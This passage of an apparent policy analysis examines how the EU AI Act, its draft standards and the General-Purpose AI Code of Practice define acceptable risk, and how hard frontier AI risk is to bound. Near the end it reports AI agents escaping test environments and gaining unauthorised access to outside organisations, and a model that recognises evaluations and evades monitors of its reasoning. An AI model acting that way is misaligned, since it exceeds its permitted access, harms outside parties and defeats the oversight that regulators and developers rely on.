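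Teichmann also links the acceptability test to ALARP, so that a residual risk would be acceptable if reducing it further cost far too much. That would merge two requirements that Article 9 keeps separate. The emergency software that misses 1 in 200 heart attacks would pass, because no further improvement is available at a reasonable price. But Teichmann also writes that a provider should not deploy a system if an unacceptable risk remains even after state-of-the-art measures, which is the better reading of Article 9.

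The principle of proportionality, which EU legislation has to respect, offers a more promising route to a similar result. A court could use it, together with the "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4, to excuse a provider from a measure with huge costs and tiny benefits. Cost would then affect how far Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk, but not the requirement to keep the remaining risk acceptable. This would not automatically bring in ALARP's heavy weighting in favour of safety, which British courts developed for a differently worded duty.

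### What the draft standard leaves to providers

The Act's wording is general, so the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that supply the technical detail, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228.

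The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It covers the process of setting these criteria, both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and makes providers responsible for having a management policy on how to set them. Two companies could follow the standard, sell similar emergency software and accept very different numbers of missed heart attacks.

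A single acceptable level of risk for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because uses such as exam grading and ambulance dispatch are so different. The standards organisations could instead have set levels for particular uses, or the Commission could issue guidance on them. Without either, a provider's criteria are useful for checking whether it has been consistent, but much less useful for judging whether the public is adequately protected.

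The draft also supports a concern that Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise about the requirement to minimise risk. It describes the state of the art as "what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include the latest research. If market surveillance authorities accept good practice as proof that a provider has done everything technically feasible, providers will only have to keep up with the industry, which is less demanding than the duty in the Act.

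The drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In Germany, the comment period on the bilingual edition ended on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Critics of the missing risk levels may have to wait for a later edition. Under a temporary procedure, an AI standard that passes the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the drafters then deal with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

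The quality management standard under the Act is further along. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### Can a violation of rights be an acceptable risk?

Article 9 applies the same test to fundamental rights as to health and safety, and many people find the test harder to accept for rights. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects 1 in 1,000 female applicants because of their sex. Each of these women has suffered unlawful discrimination, even if the company considers the rate acceptable because human recruiters discriminate more often. The benefit to other applicants does not make it lawful either. Lawyers usually ask whether an interference with a right is justified, for example whether it is necessary for a legitimate aim. On this view, a scale of acceptable risk wrongly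 treats the violation of a right as a harm that enough benefit can outweigh.

The objection goes too far if it rules out every accepted limit on risk. Criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, but few conclude that a state must abolish trials. The state must instead keep such errors rare and correct them when they come to light. The right to life is also a fundamental right, yet the EU sets exposure limits for carcinogens that have no known safe dose. Accepting some chance of a violation is different from declaring the violation lawful, and the victim can keep a right to compensation even if the provider judged the risk acceptable.

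The objection is stronger when the violation is systematic and the provider knows about it. Teichmann thinks such residual bias would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with anti-discrimination law, which therefore sets the limit. In less clear cases, such as how much loss of privacy is tolerable, somebody has to make a political judgement. The draft standard includes an annex on setting acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences", but it is only guidance, and the provider would still apply it. This difficulty matters more for surveillance and discrimination than for an engineered pandemic, where people can at least agree on what to count.

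### Uses that the Act prohibits

The legislature banned some practices altogether rather than let providers weigh the risk. Article 5, reproduced with its latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the software never makes a mistake. It also prohibits anyone from building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

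These prohibitions ban listed uses regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. A regulator who finds an employer using such software does not have to estimate how likely it is to hurt anyone, and the employer cannot escape the ban by adding safeguards. This makes the rule easy to apply when nobody can estimate the risk. But it also stops harmless instances of a listed use, while a dangerous use that nobody thought to list stays legal unless another rule covers it.

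Some parts of Article 5 still depend on probability. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Police may use live facial recognition in public for only a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, and they must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm that would occur if they did not use it.

In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). A system made for that purpose is illegal, but a general image generator is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital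 in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

For general image generators, the legislature turned a ban on a use into a duty to make that use unlikely, again without setting a numerical limit. It had little choice, because the provider of a general-purpose system does not decide what each customer does with it. The same problem would arise with a ban on using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which Article 5 does not mention. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so also banning the use of AI to make one would add little. A ban aimed at developers would have to specify how good their safeguards must be.

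The new wording also counts against reading ALARP into Article 9, because the 2026 law that added a standard of reasonableness to Article 5 left "technically feasible" in Article 9 unchanged.

### When the duties apply

Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment and credit. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission had proposed tying the dates to the availability of standards, but the adopted law sets fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if prEN 18228 is late again.

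Some products may never have to meet Article 9 in full. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases. It could exempt medical devices this way, and their manufacturers would then follow the medical device rule, which allows for benefits to patients. Machinery moves to its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements.

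Systems already on sale also get a grace period. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A provider that makes a significant change must comply in full, even if the change was meant to make the system safer. The rule therefore gives providers of older systems a reason to put off redesigns that Article 9 would otherwise require.

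## What the Code of Practice asks of the most capable models

The AI Act's duties for frontier models have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. Article 55 imposes these duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model, but the paragraph does not specify how far mitigation must go. Article 9 requires the provider of a recruitment tool to reduce risk as far as technically feasible and to leave only acceptable risk, but Article 55(1) contains neither test. A filter that stops one dangerous request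 in ten mitigates the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, as does one that stops 99 in 100.

The target comes from a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance.

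In the Safety and Security Chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask each signatory to adopt a "Framework", a written account of how it manages systemic risk. The Framework is meant to ensure that the systemic risks from the signatory's models "are acceptable".

### How a provider decides that risk is acceptable

Before a provider releases a model, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide under Commitment 4 of the Chapter whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

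The provider first defines tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do. It may also use risk estimates or the model's tendencies, such as deception. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so the provider must always describe a more dangerous model than the one it is about to release. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

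The provider then has to explain how it will use the tiers and why this ensures that each risk, and all the risks together, are acceptable. It also describes the safeguards a model needs at each tier.

When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that don't reveal everything the model can do, and for people who get around the safeguards.

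Finally, the provider may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the provider must make them acceptable before proceeding, if necessary by restricting, withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Suppose a provider tests its model on 100 laboratory problems that a novice would face in making a virus. It has decided that a model needs a filter on biological questions and close monitoring of users only if it solves 60 or more. The new model solves 54. Without a margin, the provider would release it without them. But if better prompting and further training raised earlier models' scores by up to eight points, a ten-point margin would put this model in the higher tier. The provider would have to add the filter and the monitoring, and then consider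 how easily users could get around them.

Commitment 4 is a form of bounding, but each provider sets its own limit. A competitor could set its tier at 75 problems with a margin of five and release an equally capable model without a filter. Both companies would comply with Commitment 4 if they could justify their choices.

The Chapter contains no figure for an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but Samwald and colleagues allow these estimates to be qualitative, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical". A provider could therefore complete the process without stating a numerical probability. Because the tiers mostly measure a model's abilities, how well they limit risk depends on how well those abilities predict harm.

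OpenAI, one of the signatories, set out its own test in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a few months before the code appeared. For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches the "High" tier if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the "Critical" tier needs such safeguards during development too.

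OpenAI's wording combines the two rules, much as the Commission did in 2000 with its "minimum acceptable level". The word "sufficiently" makes it a bounding rule, since OpenAI may stop reducing the risk once it is low enough, but the company does not state what probability would qualify. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

Companies without a framework can start from a sample published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The sample draws mainly on the Chapter, includes a section on risk acceptance, and has placeholders for companies to fill in.

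The provider bears the burden of proof. By the time a model goes on sale, the provider must normally give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. This includes the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But unlike the maker of a medicine or a pesticide, the provider does not need approval before selling the model.

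### What the recital on precaution adds

Recital (g) of the Chapter is headed "Precautionary Principle". In its first sentence, the signatories recognise the "important role" of the principle, particularly where missing or poor data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. This is close to the EU courts' view of precaution.

The second sentence begins with "Accordingly" and contains the only consequence the drafters drew from the principle, which is that when providers identify systemic risks, they should take into account where current trends in model adoption and development are heading.

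This is useful, because a provider does not analyse or guard against a risk it has not identified. Suppose a few electricity companies use a model to help run their networks, and the number of companies doing so doubles every six months. A fault in the model could not black out a continent today, but it might in three years. A provider that considered only current use could miss this risk.

But extrapolating a trend is not especially precautionary. A forecaster with no interest in safety would do the same, and a trend that levels off could be a reason to drop a risk from the list. Under the Commission's 2000 Communication, scientific uncertainty affected what an authority could do about a danger, whereas in recital (g) it affects only which dangers a provider considers. The recital contains no instruction to hold back a model, or to resolve doubts in favour of the public, when the data are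 poor.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a clearer precautionary rule, but only among the drafters' working principles, which called for stricter measures for higher risk tiers "or uncertain risks of severe harm". Recital (c) of the final Chapter also deals with proportionality, but it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk without mentioning uncertainty.

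Most of the precaution in the final text comes from Commitment 4. A provider with unreliable tests needs a wider safety margin than one with good tests, which has much the same effect as comparing the limit with a cautious upper estimate of the risk. A provider may also proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable, so it may not go ahead if it cannot tell.

The margin is a weaker protection than it appears, because the provider also chooses the limit. In the laboratory example, a limit of 75 problems with a margin of 15 triggers the safeguards at 60, as would a limit of 60 with no margin. The AI Office therefore cannot tell how cautious a provider is from the width of its margin. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk, but they set no minimum width and no required level of confidence.

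Setting a safety margin also requires some idea of how wrong an estimate could be. The Chapter suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments were in the past, which is sensible for tests of biological knowledge that companies have run on many models. For loss of control there is little such history, and the tests may measure the wrong abilities altogether, in which case a wider margin would not help. The margin can therefore provide the rest of the precaution when the danger is familiar but its size is uncertain. When people do not know what form the harm would take, precaution depends almost entirely on whether the provider is willing to admit that it cannot judge the risk.

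### The state of the art and the lost duty to go further

The Chapter also aims, in part, to minimise risk. In recital (a), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Ruling out a risk conclusively is much harder than showing that it is acceptable. As the recital is worded, a provider would often still need the best available safeguards even if its model's risk were well below the accepted limit.

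The commitments reflect this only in part. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models and estimate risk, but their filters, refusal training and other safety measures only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Because the stated aim of these measures is to make the risk acceptable, a provider could argue that reducing it further is unnecessary.

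Signatories still face some pressure to improve. They must reassess their Frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on sale and keep them at least state of the art. Because each Framework describes the safeguards for every tier, a company that relied on an outdated filter would have to justify it. But following "best practice" is one accepted way to meet the Code's standard of "appropriate", and the glossary defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. Providers therefore help set the standard they must meet, which is also a problem in medical device law.

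The third draft, from March 2025, contained a duty to go beyond acceptable risk. Its commitments differ from the final ones in several ways.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | Comparing risk with the criteria serves to "inform" it | Allowed only if the provider determines that the risks are acceptable |
| Risk that is already acceptable | "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" | No duty in the commitment to reduce it further |
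| Safety measures | Proportionate and state of the art | Appropriate |
| Security against theft | At least level 3 on a scale from the research institute RAND | A goal that the provider defines, covering at least outside attackers other than states, and insiders |

The third draft left the details of its commitments to separate measures. If we compare only the commitments, the final text is stricter about risks above the limit and more lenient about risks below it. In the hypothetical comparison of bounding and minimising, system A was already below the limit. The third draft would have required its operator to add the cheap safeguard if this was "appropriate", while the final commitments allow the operator to leave the system as it is. For system B, which was above the limit, the third draft's commitment left room for the operator to continue after considering the result, but the final text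 requires it to stop.

For catastrophic risks, this was probably a good trade, because in that example system B caused far more expected deaths than the missing safeguard on system A. "As appropriate" was also vague, and companies could have argued indefinitely about what it required. But the drafters could have kept a duty to adopt cheap safeguards alongside the firm rule on proceeding, much as Article 9 does.

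Setting acceptance criteria had support outside the large companies. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the measure on these criteria in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, for making release decisions more transparent. It was less happy with the choice of systemic risks and considered two of the categories among the most problematic.

### Who signed and what the AI Office has done

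The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A provider that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, but it can show compliance in other ways. It has not promised to keep risk acceptable or to stop when it cannot. To hold such a company to a limit, the AI Office would have to derive one from the word "mitigate" in that article. Even for signatories, the Chapter's objectives state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

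The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that people who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

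The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such requests come before any formal investigation.

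The August requests came weeks after a series of security incidents at AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

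Drawing on Euronews reporting, Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

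Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. But Article 55(1) expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the duties began only at release. If the lawyers are right, the law limits risk only once a model is on the market, although the summer's incidents show that a model can do damage before then. The Code's signatories have promised more, because under Commitment 4 they may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable.

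In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged EU leaders to go further and have the AI Office follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

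The letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity is small. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The questions so far concern incidents and procedures, so the answers can show that a company tested its model carelessly or ignored its own Framework. They are less suited to showing that the company accepted too much risk, because neither the Act nor the code sets a limit with which the AI Office could compare the company's choice. The AI Office could still reject a weak justification. For example, a company that called its risk of losing control of a model acceptable, and then lost control of one during a test, would have trouble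 defending its safety margin.

### Is "systemic risk" too flexible?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the problem begins with the concept of systemic risk. In finance, the term refers to well-documented failures that spread from one institution to others, as in the subprime mortgage crisis of 2008. In the AI Act, it also covers effects on health, democracy and fundamental rights, many of them speculative and hard to quantify. Carey concludes that lawmakers used the term as a substitute for knowledge they lacked about general-purpose models, and that the Act therefore turns uncertainty into a flexible legal category without reducing it.

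The way the Act identifies these models supports part of the criticism. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever those models improve. The Act also uses computing-power thresholds, which the Commission can change, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Act classifies every general-purpose model as either having systemic risk or not, and Carey thinks this abandons the idea of matching duties to the size of the risk.

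Carey does not want to leave general-purpose AI unregulated. The more practical complaint is that systemic risk is such an open-ended concept that providers are left to decide what it means. Another is that the Act addresses systemic risk in models but not sufficiently in the systems companies build on them, so a system could cause large-scale harm without falling into any of the high-risk categories.

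Flexibility is easier to defend if the law is meant to be precautionary. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance let authorities set the critical threshold case by case. If a legislature had listed exact dangers in 2024, it might well have left out an AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company. A comparison with the most advanced models also stays current as the frontier changes within months.

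The code supplies some of what Carey finds missing. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, and requires measurable tiers and written reasons. The duties also vary with the tier a model reaches, which adds some of the proportionality that the yes-or-no classification lacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

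This reply works for the category but not for the limit. A loose category does little harm when it only determines which models need a careful assessment, because the assessment follows. A limit determines whether a model may go on sale, and it hardly restricts a provider that can adjust it freely. Carey's point about private actors therefore applies more strongly to Commitment 4 than to the definition of systemic risk.

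Writing the criteria down in advance gives some protection, since the provider has to explain any later change. But it may confirm its first Framework as late as two weeks before the model goes on sale, when it probably has most of the test results. It may also revise the criteria later, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

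## Whether frontier AI risk can be measured against a limit

Keeping risk below an accepted limit works only if someone can estimate the risk. AI developers have no long accident record to base an estimate on, so they mostly measure what their models can do instead.

### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

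Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because developers can test for such abilities before release. Koessler and colleagues consider ability a better indicator of risk than the computing power used in training. They would use computing power only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer study.

The harm a model does depends on its capabilities, who can use it, what they attack and how well their targets can defend themselves. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One sells access to 500 security firms that it has checked, and the other publishes its model's weights. Both models are above the same capability threshold, but criminals can freely use only the second. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, for example if hospitals repair their software or if more criminals learn to use AI.

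Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add that developers usually test each ability separately, although an attacker combines them. And because developers do not measure the risk itself, they cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether that is enough.

Capability thresholds are more useful for judging the risk from weak models than from strong ones. A model that cannot help with any step of an attack adds little risk, however many attackers there are. But knowing that a model can help with every step is not enough to determine whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

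### A risk model for ransomware

Murray and colleagues tried to fill this gap for cyberattacks. They built risk models for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In the scenario they studied in most detail, moderately skilled criminals attack small businesses with ransomware. The attackers break in through a program exposed to the internet, steal the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand money.

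The expected damage per year is the product of four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. If AI brings in 20 more groups and raises attempts to 25 per group, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the total rises to $288 million a year, although no factor has doubled.

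Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that the attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

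Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline without AI using police and industry data, past cases and expert review. Much of the data came from before criminals widely used AI. No data exist on how AI changes each factor, so they used two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a particular problem and all the easier ones, then estimate factors such as how many groups would attack with it and how often they would succeed.

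Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. For each factor and each level of ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. This produced a spread of possible figures for yearly damage.

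Human experts made these estimates for only one scenario, because the work took too long to repeat for the rest. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every problem in both sets increased it further.

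In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the extreme outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore came from the method.

Where both groups made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on the probabilities of success, but not on the number of attackers or the damage. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to increase expected damage at most fivefold. If the simulated experts predicted a twofold increase and the humans a twentyfold one, the regulator's decision would depend on which group it asked.

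Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Expert estimates may also miss rare and extremely costly attacks. The results are still useful for comparing how much AI helps with different kinds of attack and for identifying where better data would most reduce the uncertainty.

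Cybercrime is also the easiest of the major dangers to model, because ransomware attacks happen often. For a kind of attack that has never happened, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so applying a percentage increase gives no useful estimate. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would need a different approach. Their method therefore excludes loss of control and probably the worst biological attacks, the dangers for which people most want a limit.

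### How many tests without a failure?

A developer could try to avoid expert judgement by testing the model until the results alone show that failures are rare enough. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *p* × *n* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

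A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. The developer needs about three million such trials to show that the rate is below one in a million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

Software can send a model three million requests, but the requests also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer produces them by rewording 1,000 questions, it may learn little more than it would from the original 1,000. Matching real use is difficult because an attacker looks for a kind of request that the developer did not try.

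A low failure rate per request can still mean many failures. A model that answers a billion requests a year and fails once in a million would fail 1,000 times a year. The developer needs a risk model to estimate how many of those failures would lead to an attack.

Nobody can directly test the yearly chance of a catastrophe, because each trial would be a year in which society used the model. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Three such years would show only, with the same confidence, that the chance is below 63%.

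### The chance that the argument is wrong

Since testing cannot show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, a developer has to argue from theory, indirect evidence and risk models. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting probability holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

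P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where the report is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

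A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals that estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the underlying theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

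In AI, the theory is probably the weakest part, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, but the argument has a 1-in-10 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the yearly risk is 1 in 100. The total yearly risk is then 1 in 1,000, ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

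When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as well make the estimate too high as too low.

They also say that small risks can still be established despite this problem, because a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two independent arguments each put the risk at one in a billion and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about two in a billion. But independent arguments are hard to get for AI, because two safety arguments can fail together if they rely on the same tests or both assume that the model behaves normally during tests.

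Even this calculation does not produce a reliable upper bound, because it relies on guesses about how likely a flaw is and how large the risk would be if there were one. It is more useful for recognizing when an estimate is too small to be believable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance that somebody had made a mistake was far larger, so the extreme smallness of the estimate added almost no assurance.

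### The collider precedent

Physicists had already tried to show that a catastrophe was unlikely enough at an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, before its experiments began. Some people feared that the collider might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists responded with evidence from astronomy. Particles from space have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars do not explode as often as they would if strangelets formed easily.

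One group concluded that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this figure by the world population of about six billion and got 120 expected deaths. By the same calculation, the other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version of that group's paper had said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

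Kent objected that the bounds alone were too weak to reassure anyone. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The bounds were only upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero, as the accepted theory implied. His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly as high as the bound, and he doubted that the government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The precautionary form of bounding applies the same test, since it compares the limit with an upper estimate.

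After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew its reassuring remarks. But as Kent understood it, the US government had already approved the experiments partly because of the original version, and the laboratory did not seek a new approval.

He also compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste. As he read them, these rules forbid a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard would require a yearly risk of killing everyone far below 1 in 10¹⁵. Even the most favourable collider bound was about 2,000 times too high to meet that standard.

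The physicists had much better evidence than AI developers have. Their theory had passed many tests, and similar events had occurred in nature for billions of years. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, because no earlier system has had the same abilities. If the physicists' bounds did not meet the standard, a developer's case for a frontier model is unlikely to meet it either. A less strict limit would be easier to meet, but it would allow more expected deaths.

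### Models that recognise tests

Developers' tests would be even weaker evidence if models behaved differently during them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes the company's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes findings from the card that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

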